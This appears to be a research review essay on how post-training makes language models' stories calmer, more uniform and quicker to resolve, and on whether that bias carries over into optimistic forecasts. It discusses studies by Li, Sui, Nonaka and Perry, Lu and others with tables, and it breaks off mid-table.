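Sui and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with a three-step pipeline. First, the model breaks an admired story, such as Shirley Jackson's "The Lottery", into seven scenes and notes the technique each one uses. It then adapts that list to a new premise, stating what the reader learns in each scene and what stays hidden. Finally, it writes the story from this plan.

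One prompt asks for a story with a quiet, ambiguous ending about a film star who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop and gets talking to its unimpressed owner. In the story Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote directly from this prompt, the owner puts up with the actor's charm for a while and then, 64% of the way through, offers him tea in the back room. The no-rate fell to 0.29 there and stayed low. The two confide in each other over tea, and neither suggests that he leave before the photographers do.

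In the pipeline version, he has blood on his cheek and asks for poetry. She tells him about a cat that died three years ago and says she still steps over the place where it slept. He pays £4.50 for a book and goes out into the rain. She enters the sale in the wrong column and waits a moment before correcting it. The no-rate stays above 0.85 for the first 85% of the story.

Both versions end quietly, as the prompt required. The first makes it clear early on that the two characters will get along, while the second never makes this fully clear.

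Across all 32 prompts, the late no-rate rose for each of the three models tested:

| | Direct | With pipeline | Share of gap to *New Yorker* closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.137 | 0.340 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.443 | 41% |

Sonnet's mean no-rate rose from 0.606 to 0.749, closing about 90% of the gap, while GPT-5.2's improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No model's EQ-Bench score changed significantly. Sonnet did equally well without the first step, so most of the benefit seems to come from planning what to withhold rather than from studying Jackson.

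These results depend on the same predictor and the same judge. When Sui and colleagues replaced the judge's verdicts with the scholars' on the six stories from the reading exercise, a small advantage for the pipeline stories (0.020) became a disadvantage (−0.095). The sample is too small to settle anything, as they acknowledge, but the reversal is a reason not to take the improvement for granted. If the improvement holds up, early resolution, like the happy endings of the previous section, is largely a default that better instructions can change.

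### Friends, enemies and subplots

Tension usually needs conflict, and researchers have looked for conflict more directly. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, Nonaka and Perry (2025) mapped the relationships between characters in science fiction. They compared about 250 stories each from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash with 168 human stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older, out-of-copyright books.

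The program cuts each story into about a hundred short passages and classifies the sentiment of each as positive or negative. Two characters who appear in the same passage get a tie, worth +1 if the passages they share are positive on balance and −1 if they are negative. The average tie was −0.061 in the human stories, so slightly under half of the ties were positive. In the model stories, the average ranged from 0.235 for GPT-4o mini to 0.659 for GPT-4o, so between 62% and 83% of the ties were positive.

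Nonaka and Perry also examined the negative ties separately. Density is the share of possible ties that exist. Clustering is how often two characters tied to the same third character are also tied to each other.

| | Density of negative ties | Clustering of negative ties | Clustering of positive ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.253 | 0.072 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.254 | 0.139 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.222 | 0.212 | 0.589 |
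| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.261 | 0.209 | 0.531 |
| Human authors | 0.313 | 0.395 | 0.259 |

In the models' stories, the friends form a close group and the hostile pairs are scattered. In the human stories, three or more characters are often at odds with one another.

By a rough estimate, stories from three of the four models contain at least as much hostility between characters as the human stories, along with much more friendliness. The densities in the table appear to leave out characters who have no negative ties, so they don't measure hostility across the whole cast. The models' full networks are about twice as dense as the human ones because more of their characters appear together. Multiplying each group's overall density by its share of negative ties gives the approximate share of all possible pairs that are hostile, which is about 10% for the human stories, 6% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini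 1.5 Flash, 13% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 18% for GPT-4o mini.

The ties that the program counts as "hostile" also reflect the mood of shared scenes more than conflict between characters. Two loyal friends trapped together in a failing spaceship would get a negative tie because the passage is grim. The study's evidence is therefore closer to the work on valence than it first appears. Its human stories are also mostly decades old, and may differ from modern science fiction almost as much as they differ from the models' stories.

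Russell and colleagues compared plot structure in stories by newer models and by human authors. They had Gemini 3 Flash answer 304 questions about each story, and in a check on 12 stories its answers agreed well with those of two human readers. There were no subplots in 79% of the model stories, compared with 57% of the human ones. The protagonist's own choices settled the plot in 69% of the model stories and 46% of the human ones. The resolution was internal, with a character coming to understand or accept something, in 47% of the model stories and 27% of the human ones.

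The last of these may be the most relevant to conflict. A widow in a story can make peace with her grief without a dispute or any further loss. The outcome needn't be happy, since people come to accept terrible things. Human authors were also more likely to leave the protagonist's choices morally ambiguous (59%, compared with 38%), and their surprises made readers rethink earlier scenes more.

These figures probably overstate how different human and model stories are in general, because the researchers chose the features that best separated them. Length may also contribute, since three of the five models wrote stories of about 3,000 words while the human ones averaged 6,400, and a short story has less room for a subplot. Russell and colleagues showed that a classifier using such features works just as well on stories of matched length, but the percentages come from stories of very different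 lengths.

Some of the conflict that remains in model stories is very mild. *The AI Fiction Paradox* describes a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories that one model wrote from one prompt, varied by country. According to the essay, the usual protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and resolves a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events. This plot changed little from country to country, but a study of one prompt can't show how common it is in other model stories.

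The difference can appear in the first line. Beguš noticed that her crowdworkers often opened with the problem, as in "Sam didn't know she wasn't human," while the GPT stories first introduced the setting and characters. Many of the crowdworkers' stories were also badly structured or incoherent, and those flaws would also make their endings hard to guess.

The newer models differ in how their stories lack conflict. Among the five that Russell and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 subverted expectations most often and tended to leave reconciliations ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most restrained. Events in its stories escalated less than in those by the other models or the human authors, and its endings tended to be quiet. This makes its stories flatter, but not necessarily more cheerful.

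## What post-training changes: more positive, or more muted?

Most studies of model-written stories test only the finished assistant, so they can't show which habits come from post-training. Li and colleagues could examine this more directly because the Allen Institute for AI releases its Olmo models at several stages of training. They had four versions of one 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue the same human stories: the base model and the versions after SFT, after DPO, and after RLVR, the final stage.

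In one story, a painter wakes up after a room he painted seems to have become part of ordinary life. In the human continuation, he smells bacon and realizes that Paul must be cooking breakfast. The base model's continuation begins "Something was terribly wrong." In the final model's version, the painter sits up with creaking joints but feels "strangely refreshed". He is both happier and calmer than the base model's painter, so we can't tell from this one example whether training made the writing more positive or more muted.

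### Emotion at each stage of training

Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from the workshop collection Tell Me a Story and 100 from StoryStar. Each version of the model wrote five continuations from each of the four cut points.

A classifier then gave every sentence one of 28 emotion labels, which Li and colleagues grouped into families. "Conflict" covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, so it refers to expressed feeling and not to the plot. If a character calmly poisoned his brother, the sentence might well count as neutral. "Surprise and curiosity" also includes confusion and realization. These are the percentages of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories:

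| | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Threat and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Warmth and affiliation | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Other | 7.3 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

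The classifier is only moderately accurate. When sorting test sentences into conflict, surprise and curiosity, neutral or anything else, it agreed 66% of the time with reference labels from another model, GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues argue that such errors make the human and model texts look more alike than they are. That holds if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both kinds of text. Li and colleagues tested it on literary prose that didn't include the models' continuations, so its accuracy on those is unknown.

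### Less anger, but no more warmth

The final model's continuations contain 12 percentage points less conflict than the human ones, 8 points less surprise and curiosity, and 16 points more neutral narration. They also contain slightly less warmth and slightly more sadness, the opposite of what we'd expect if training had made the model cheerful.

The SFT and final models had the same prompt, so comparing them gives cleaner evidence of the same pattern. From SFT to the final model, warmth, sadness and threat each grew by roughly a fifth to a quarter, conflict fell by about a quarter, and surprise and curiosity halved. The training after SFT made the stories calmer without favoring pleasant feelings over unpleasant ones.

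Average valence could still rise if neutral sentences replace grim ones. Conflict, sadness and threat together make up 36.6% of the human sentences and 28.9% of the final model's, while warmth hardly differs. The drop in grim sentences may partly explain the higher valence and lower arousal that Tian and colleagues found in GPT-4's film synopses, but not the synopses' story arcs, which people assigned.

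Li and colleagues didn't sort the endings into good and bad, so their classifier would label a bad ending neutral if it was told in neutral sentences. The continuations that start 90% of the way through come closest to isolating the endings. There, conflict and surprise together, which Li and colleagues call affective charge, account for 39.5% of the sentences written by people, 29.2% of the SFT model's and 19.5% of the final model's. When the models wrote the last 60% of the story, the SFT model matched the human authors, at 42.5% compared with 42.0%, while the DPO model reached only 22.6%. So the SFT model was muted mainly near the end of stories, which fits the early resolution found in other studies, and the DPO model was muted from much earlier on.

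### Is the tuned model farther from human writing?

Li and colleagues claim that post-training overcorrects the base model's excess emotion, leaving conflict, surprise and neutral narration farther from human levels than before. Their figures do show overcorrection, but only neutral narration ends up farther away, and only slightly, going from 15.5 points below the human level to 16.4 above. Conflict gets closer, going from 26.7 points above to 12.3 below, and so do surprise and curiosity, which go from 11.5 above to 8.0 below.

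Going by the table, about 38% of the base model's sentences would need a different label to match the human mix. The share is about 12% after SFT, 20% after DPO and 21% for the final model. SFT closed most of the gap with the human authors, and DPO then reopened part of it.

The claim matters because Li and colleagues use it against a rival interpretation, in which post-training acts like a good editor who cuts the base model's excesses. Their better argument is that the final model barely adjusts to the kind of story it is continuing, whereas a good editor wouldn't make different kinds of story so alike. Affective charge varies by about 18 points across the three collections in the human continuations, but by only about 3 in the final model's, from 20.7% for *The New Yorker* to 17.3% for StoryStar.

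The results for the two smaller collections also look different from those for the magazine:

| | Human | Base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell Me a Story: conflict | 11.2 | 12.2 | 5.9 |
| Tell Me a Story: surprise and curiosity | 15.2 | 32.7 | 13.6 |
| Tell Me a Story: neutral | 36.2 | 28.8 | 40.2 |
| StoryStar: conflict | 9.9 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| StoryStar: surprise and curiosity | 13.3 | 23.7 | 12.1 |
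| StoryStar: neutral | 38.6 | 34.3 | 38.8 |

Here the base model's stories had about as much conflict as the human authors' stories, and post-training cut it roughly in half, so the claim about conflict holds for these two collections. On the other two measures, the final model ends up close to the human level. Across all three collections, this model differs from human authors most clearly in writing stories with less conflict.

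#### Problems with the base model as a starting point

The base model's 46.7% conflict on *New Yorker* stories is strange because the model shows no such excess on the other two collections. Li and colleagues suggest that emotionally charged genres are overrepresented in web text, but that should have affected all three collections.

Sentence length may be part of the reason. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged 12 sentences of about 41 words each, while the human ones averaged 56 sentences of about 16 words. A longer sentence is more likely to contain an angry phrase, and the classifier gives each sentence a single label. The base model's sentences were shorter for the other two collections, at about 29 and 23 words. Post-training may therefore remove less conflict than it seems to.

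The prompts also differed. Only the tuned versions got a chat format and instructions to continue the story to its conclusion. A model told to finish a story will probably write more resolution than one that simply continues it, whatever its training.

To check this, Li and colleagues gave the base model the same instructions as plain text before the story. On *New Yorker* stories, affective charge fell from 79.0% to 68.9%, compared with 36.5% after SFT. The instructions alone account for about a quarter of the drop between the base model and SFT. They made almost no difference on the other two collections. This check didn't include the chat format, so the full effect of the prompt could be larger.

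The later steps don't have this problem. From SFT to the final model, affective charge fell from 36.6% to 20.7% on *New Yorker* stories, from 24.3% to 19.5% on Tell Me a Story, and from 25.5% to 17.3% on StoryStar. Nearly all of the drop came with DPO, and RLVR added little.

#### Other model families

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Each cell gives affective charge before and after tuning, with the human level for the same stories in brackets.

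| | *New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The tuned version has a lower charge in all nine comparisons, which Li and colleagues count as support for their main result. But the tuned models' charge is within about two points of the human authors' on *New Yorker* stories and above it on the other collections. Tuned Llama has more than twice as much conflict and surprise as the amateur writers.

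Tuning generally seems to make models calmer than their base versions, though some of the drops are small enough that the change of prompt could explain them. So far, only Olmo has been found to be calmer than human authors.

### Even steps

The other families do share one difference from human writing. Li and colleagues converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance from each sentence to the next. For each continuation they divided the standard deviation of these distances by their mean:

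$$\text{CV}=\frac{\text{sd}(d_2,\dots,d_T)}{\text{mean}(d_2,\dots,d_T)}$$

This measure is high when a story stays on one subject for a while and then jumps, and low when it moves by equal amounts each time. On *New Yorker* stories it falls from 0.104 for human writers to 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after SFT and 0.081 after DPO and RLVR, so by this measure the final model is farther from human writing than the base model was. Tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma also fall below the human level on all three collections.

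The final Olmo model's average step is slightly larger than the human average, so it isn't just writing more cautiously. Its score also depends less on sentence order. When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation, the human score dropped by 0.023 and the final model's by only 0.005.

In one example, a snorkeler floats on the waves and wishes the moment could last forever. In the human version, a bell from the boat then calls everyone back for lunch, ending the trip. In the final model's version, a shadow moves along the sand, the snorkeler freezes, and the suspense keeps building. The human passage scores 0.42 and the model's 0.11, which means the model's passage moves in more even steps. Most readers would probably still find the shadow more suspenseful than the lunch bell, so even steps are different from low tension, and they are unrelated to how happy a story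 is.

Post-training also makes a model's continuations more alike. Li and colleagues compared the five continuations that each version wrote from the same opening. Variation in style was 83% of the base model's level after SFT, 37% after DPO and 43% in the final model. Because this compares versions of a model with each other, it avoids the unfairness of measuring one model against thousands of different human writers.

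### The uncertainty gap

A related study, *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), measures how predictable the words are. Sui tested 28 open models on stories from *The New Yorker* and Tell Me a Story. Sui also led the 100-Endings study, but the method here works on individual sentences and doesn't involve guessing how a story ends.

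At each point in a human story, the model receives everything so far and writes a continuation as long as the author's next sentence. The same model then scores both sentences by their average surprisal:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid \text{story so far},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_1,\dots,t_n$ are the sentence's tokens. A sentence scores high if it contains many words to which the model assigned low probability. For base models, the human sentence in *New Yorker* stories typically scored 2.1 to 2.3 times as high as the model's own. Tuning raised this ratio in most model families, from 2.15 to 2.99 for Olmo 3 32B and from 2.21 to 3.90 for Gemma 3 4B. The ratio stayed about the same for Llama 3.1 8B and fell very slightly for Mistral Small 24B.

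These ratios exaggerate how predictable the models' writing is. A model picks words it assigns high probability, so its own sentences will score as less surprising than someone else's. When Sui had Llama 3.1 8B score sentences by four other tuned models, the human sentences were only 1.02 to 1.16 times as surprising as the models'. On *New Yorker* stories, for instance, the human sentences averaged 3.11 and Olmo 3 7B's averaged 3.06.

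All four of those models were tuned, so the independent scoring doesn't test what post-training changed. The evidence on that still comes from the self-scored ratios, which indicate how confident a model is in its own choices. Most tuned models assigned higher probability to their own sentences than their base versions did, which is consistent with the decline in variety among Olmo's five continuations.

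Sui relies more on a second measure, pointwise mutual information, which subtracts the score a sentence would get without the story:

$$\text{PMI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log p(t_i\mid \text{story so far},\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})-\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\big]$$

This measure shows how much the story so far helps to predict the next sentence. If the clerk at the mechanic's bank has her keys out, the story helps a lot in predicting that she locks the door, but very little in predicting a memory from the mechanic's childhood. With Llama as the independent scorer, the median for *New Yorker* stories was 1.31 for the human sentences and between 1.73 and 1.93 for the four models, which means the models' sentences depend more closely on what came before.

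Neither measure captures mood, since "The bank took the house" can be just as predictable as "he paid the bank". Results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that predictability and emotional muting can also change separately. In Sui's study, its tuned and base versions had almost the same surprisal ratio. In Li's, the tuned version had roughly half the base version's affective charge on *New Yorker* stories, although the change of prompt may explain some of that drop.

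### Possible causes

Li and colleagues say their experiment can locate the change in the model's writing but can't explain it. Researchers have suggested several causes, and the Olmo figures fit some better than others.

#### Assistant-style examples

The examples used in SFT mostly come from an assistant's work, such as explaining, summarizing and answering questions. Li and colleagues suggest that the style of this prose could carry over into fiction. The timing of the changes partly supports this. On *New Yorker* stories, conflict drops most between the base model and SFT, but the prompt also changes at that step, and the base model's long sentences distort the comparison. Surprise and curiosity were still above the human level after SFT and fell by half with DPO, so imitating calm examples can't be the whole explanation.

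#### A preference for the familiar

Li and colleagues also cite an argument by Jiayi Zhang and others (2025) that people who compare answers tend to prefer familiar text. Even a modest preference of this kind could have a large effect. Suppose that two endings are equally good, but the reward model gives each a bonus of $\alpha\log p_{\text{old}}(y)$ for familiarity, where $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the model gave it before this stage. If $\beta$ is the strength of reinforcement learning's penalty for drifting from the old model, the probabilities that do best are

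$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\alpha\log p_{\text{old}}(y)/\beta}=p_{\text{old}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose the old model has the mechanic pay on time in three stories out of four, and $\alpha=\beta$. The odds of a happy ending rise from 3:1 to 9:1, so the new model has him pay 90% of the time. This is a simplification, because it treats "pays" and "doesn't pay" as single endings when each covers countless texts. But it shows how raters' taste for the familiar could lead a model to write the more common ending even more often, even if the raters don't prefer happy endings.

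However, the emotion figures don't look like simple exaggeration. Conflict, the base model's most common emotion family on *New Yorker* stories, shrank. Neutral narration was the most common after SFT and grew, but the second most common, surprise and curiosity, fell by half, and several rarer families grew. Raters respond more to wording and plot than to emotion labels, so a preference for the familiar may still affect the wording and plot.

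#### What the preference data contain

Early evidence suggested that more heavily tuned models repeat themselves. For *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) collected 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, using prompts that asked for different kinds of author. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most recent and most heavily tuned of the three, kept using names such as Amara and Rachel whichever author the prompt described. Hamilton suspected that too much alignment training was the cause, but the study included no base model, and the three models differed in other ways.

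In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and David Mimno looked for the source of such habits in the training data for Olmo 3. The 11 words that dominate current models' stories, including "Elias" and "lighthouse", appear in 3.0% of the stories in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data, though the later stages contain far fewer stories.

That suggests preference training is responsible but doesn't prove it. Where the data pair a preferred answer with a rejected one, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected answers, training on the pairs wouldn't make the model more likely to write about them.

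Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters. Many of the stories in the post-training data are fan fiction or contain crude humor, so a model that avoids both may settle on the harmless stories that remain. If so, it might avoid some grim plots for the same reason. But the study covers names, places and jobs, and a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias can end happily or badly. Nobody seems to have traced happy endings through the training data in this way.

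#### A reward for positive sentiment

The most direct cause of cheerful stories would be a reward model that gives higher scores to cheerful text. People may prefer friendly answers to gloomy ones in ordinary conversations, and a reward model trained on those preferences could also give higher scores to cheerful fiction.

The Olmo figures offer little support for this. A strong reward for positive sentiment should have raised warmth and lowered sadness, but both rose between SFT and the final model, warmth by 1.1 percentage points and sadness by 1.9. In a continuation of about 43 sentences, that is roughly half an extra warm sentence and a little less than one extra sad one.

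The reward may still affect outcomes more than tone. One sentence is enough to save the mechanic's house, and changing that sentence from sad to happy would move the emotion shares by only about two points, a shift the other changes could easily hide. GPT-4's preference for arcs that end well may have come from a reward of this kind, but OpenAI hasn't released the intermediate versions needed to check.

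### Can further training reverse it?

Some evidence suggests that further training can change a model's writing habits. *Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a writing tool from Google DeepMind, describes a 2025 experiment in which Chakrabarty and others trained models further on the works of particular writers. In blind tests, judges with a creative-writing graduate's training found that the models could write short prose in those writers' styles.

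This suggests that the usual assistant voice is a default that more training can replace, at least for short passages. It's weaker evidence about endings, because a model could learn an author's sentence rhythms and still give every story a happy ending, and a short passage may not need an ending. Mirowski and colleagues also point out that writers tend to see imitating a style as an artificial task, since they want to find their own.

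Other researchers have tried to increase variety by changing the preference training itself. Li and colleagues mention one method that builds pairs in which the preferred answer is rare but good, and another that adds an originality term to DPO. These methods may not also bring back conflict or unhappy endings, since a model can write many different stories that all end happily.

Li and colleagues kept all of their continuations, so they could test for a happy-ending bias without generating new stories. People would need to read a sample from each training stage, without knowing which version of the model wrote it, and sort the endings into good, bad and unresolved. If good endings became more common between SFT and DPO, where the prompt stays the same, that would be much stronger evidence than any we have now that the bias comes from preference training.

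## Why a biased storyteller need not be a biased forecaster

Suppose a woman asks a chat-tuned model what will happen if she puts her savings into a café. Such models tend to rescue the heroes of their stories, so she might worry that this one will be too hopeful about her café as well. Her worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Chat-tuned models continue open situations with too many good outcomes.
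2. Predicting a consequence draws on the same learned tendencies as continuing a story.
3. Nothing in a request for a prediction corrects those tendencies.

Therefore, the consequences that the model predicts are too good.

The argument works only if "too many" keeps one meaning throughout, and it doesn't. In the studies of stories, it means more than human authors write. In the conclusion, it means more than happen in life. If $g$ is the share of good outcomes, the gap that matters to the café owner has two parts:

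$$g_{\text{model}}-g_{\text{life}}=(g_{\text{model}}-g_{\text{fiction}})+(g_{\text{fiction}}-g_{\text{life}})$$

Research on stories measures only the first part. If fiction is grimmer than life, the second part is negative and can cancel the first.

### Fiction adds trouble, then rescues people from it

There are good reasons to expect fiction to be grimmer. The Living Handbook of Narratology's *Tellability* explains that an incident tends to become worth telling when it breaks the expected course of events. For example, a café that opens on schedule and does fairly well would make a weak story.

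The same selection affects nonfiction. Gordon and Van Durme's *Reporting bias and knowledge acquisition* gives counts from about a trillion words of web text, in which "was late" appears 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. A model that treated these counts as real-world frequencies would predict that people are late 94% of the time.

*Misrepresentation of Overall and By-Gender Mortality Causes in Film* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2025) compares a fan-run database of over 68,000 screen deaths with US death records for 2021. The film deaths that could be sorted by gender included 2,382 suicides and 648 deaths from heart disease. In the US records, heart disease killed about 14 times as many people as suicide. This shows that films favor dramatic deaths, but not how often film characters die compared with real people.

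When a model writes calmer stories than human authors do, its stories may therefore be closer to real life. The base Olmo model wrote even more conflict than *New Yorker* authors did, so post-training may have made its stories more realistic as well as duller.

But fiction also shows people recovering more often than they do in real life. *Cardiopulmonary resuscitation in Brazilian medical television shows* (Padrao, Onuchic and colleagues, 2025) found that 43.3% of patients whose hearts stopped in hospital survived on screen, compared with 17.4% in a real Brazilian group. In *Depiction of Resuscitation on Medical Dramas*, which covers three American series, patients made a good recovery in 32% of resuscitations for medical causes, compared with 6.9% in a US registry. Television patients are much younger than real ones, which probably explains part of the gap, but a model that learned from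 the shows would still learn their survival rate.

So two quantities need separating. If $t$ is the chance that something goes wrong and $r$ is the chance of recovering from it, then

$$g=(1-t)+t\,r$$

Suppose half of real cafés get into serious trouble and 80% of those close, so 40% close overall. Suppose also that in human-written stories, every café gets into trouble and 55% close. Fiction would then overstate a new café's risk of closing by 15 percentage points and understate the risk for one already in trouble by 25 points. People often ask for advice when something has already gone wrong, and in those cases a model more optimistic than fiction would be even further from reality.

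Ordinary language may itself be a source of optimism. For *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias* (Dodds, Clark and colleagues, 2014), native speakers of ten languages rated how happy common words made them feel, from 1 to 9. The words came from 24 collections of text, including books, tweets and song lyrics, and the median rating was above the neutral score of 5 in every collection.

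That finding concerns single words, and Dodds and colleagues say it doesn't mean that all texts lean positive. *Moby Dick* and *Crime and Punishment* both score low at the end on their measure. Cheerful words can also describe a disaster, as in "the guests loved the cake until the tent caught fire". A model can therefore learn to use pleasant words often without learning that things usually turn out well.

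### One network, two kinds of request

The second premise can seem obvious, because the same network writes the stories and the forecasts. But a request for a story brings in conventions of genre that a request for a forecast doesn't. A simplified way to express this is to treat the model as a mixture of the kinds of text it has learned. For a situation $s$ and a request $q$, the probability of an outcome $o$ is

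$$p(o\mid s,q)=\sum_k p(k\mid s,q)\,p(o\mid s,k)$$

where $k$ ranges over kinds of text, such as trade statistics and feel-good novels. Suppose a forecasting request puts 95% of the weight on statistics, in which 60% of cafés survive, and 5% on novels, in which 90% do (invented figures again). The model would then give the café a 61.5% chance. Its novels are 30 points too hopeful, but its forecast is off by only 1.5.

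This requires a model to learn more than how often texts mention things. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports that models partly overcome the overreporting of unusual events, though they still reflect biases in their training text. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found signs that very large models can overcome some reporting bias when giving the typical colors of objects, but that task is very different from predicting bankruptcies.

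#### Stories about real events

Two experiments asked models about real events both directly and through stories. In *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, Pham and Cunningham (2024) describe testing ChatGPT in mid-2023, when its training data ended in September 2021, on events from 2022. They ran each prompt 100 times. GPT-4 often did worse than random guessing when asked directly for Oscar winners. When it wrote stories set in the future, it correctly picked Will Smith as best actor every time and Jessica Chastain as best actress 42% of the time, though it failed on best picture.

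The choice of speaker in the story also mattered. When the story had Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, give a speech looking back on the year, his inflation figures were on average comparable to consumers' expectations in a survey. The figures were rarely right when the speaker was an unnamed economics professor giving a lecture. ChatGPT refused direct requests for these economic forecasts, so the story had an advantage partly because it produced an answer at all.

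Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, got the opposite result with newer models. She gave 12 models 334 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, asking each question in two ways with the same news summaries. One prompt asked for a probability, and the other asked for a script, set on the day the answer became known, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the question.

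The scores below are Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| | Direct forecast | Script |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.180 | 0.269 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

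All 12 models except Qwen3-235B did worse with the script. Genre conventions got in the way. Lu had to insist in the prompt that the two forecasters are never wrong, because otherwise the models sometimes wrote scenes in which the pair discuss their failed prediction and sigh.

These experiments show that the wording of a request can change a model's answer about the same event, but not that stories make the answers more optimistic. A Brier score penalizes a forecast equally for being 20 points too high or too low. The clearest directional change Lu reports is that the scripts made both Claude Sonnet models underconfident. They gave about a 50% chance to events, not necessarily good ones, that happened about 80% of the time.

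#### A tilt could still affect both

A model could answer the two requests differently and still be ten points too high on both. This would happen if post-training made good outcomes more likely in every kind of text in the mixture formula, including trade statistics.

Post-training affects more than stories. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions trained by RLHF. On nine collections of text, the tuned versions were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even on conversations with an assistant. Training both versions further on each collection didn't remove the gap, so it wasn't merely due to a lack of recent training in predicting text.

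Li, Shi and colleagues suggest that tuned models write to an implicit plan, marked by "anchor spans", passages that recur in the same order across answers to the same prompt. When they collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60% of a tuned model's answers on average. A hundred rollouts of the café's first year might therefore share one outline, and the share that end well would be a poor estimate of her chances. This is a loss of variety rather than a tilt toward happy endings, because the shared outline could just as well end in bankruptcy. The study used older models and didn't test predictions of real events.

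In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared the predictions of 120 pairs of base and tuned models with 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the tuned models usually did better at predicting one-shot games and choices between lotteries.

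Their explanation is that tuned models predict conduct that people approve of, while real players also bluff and retaliate. This is close to the café owner's worry, since a model that expects landlords and suppliers to behave well will probably expect her café to do well too. But Shapira and colleagues scored the models by correlation, which can't detect a uniform tilt because adding 20 points to every prediction would leave it unchanged. In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were also closer to the behavior that game theory prescribes for self-interested players, and that behavior isn't especially kind.

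The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that stories and forecasts must have the same bias. A weaker version, that post-training adds some tilt to both, could still be true.

### Can the request correct the tilt?

The café owner can include facts in her question that a request for a story would normally leave out. Telling a model the real failure rate may be enough to remove the tilt, since *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found none when the question stated the base rate. However, she may not know the rate, and a rate for all cafés may not fit one on a quiet street with a difficult landlord.

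She could also ask the model to reason before it answers. Lu's direct prompt told the models to act as expert forecasters, consider what might raise or lower the probability, and give a range before a final number. Most of the models were still overconfident, especially about events to which they gave high probabilities. The prompt therefore didn't remove every systematic error, but we can't say whether this one was optimism without knowing which of those events were welcome.

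Asking for a prediction may not help much either. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to predict what a human would do, and the base models still won, by 105 comparisons to 3. With the standard prompt, they won 101 to 5.

An aggressive prompt can also overcorrect. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones. With an ordinary prompt, the tuned version of one Qwen3.5 model identified 92.8% of the sound proposals but only 19.2% of the weak ones. With an aggressive prompt, it identified 89.3% of the weak ones but only 17.2% of the sound ones. The aggressive prompt reversed the model's bias without making it much better at telling the proposals apart.

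With the ordinary prompt, the base version's results were almost identical, at 92.5% and 19.0%. Judging a proposal isn't quite forecasting, but this suggests that something other than post-training can make a model too favorable. A chat-tuned model's overly optimistic forecast might therefore be unrelated to whatever made its stories happy.

### The café in numbers

The table uses invented failure rates, given as the percentage of cafés that close. The last two columns show, in percentage points, the happy-ending bias relative to human stories and the forecasts' optimism relative to real cafés.

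| | Real cafés | Human stories | Base-model stories | Chat-model stories | Chat-model forecasts | Happy-ending bias | Forecast optimism |
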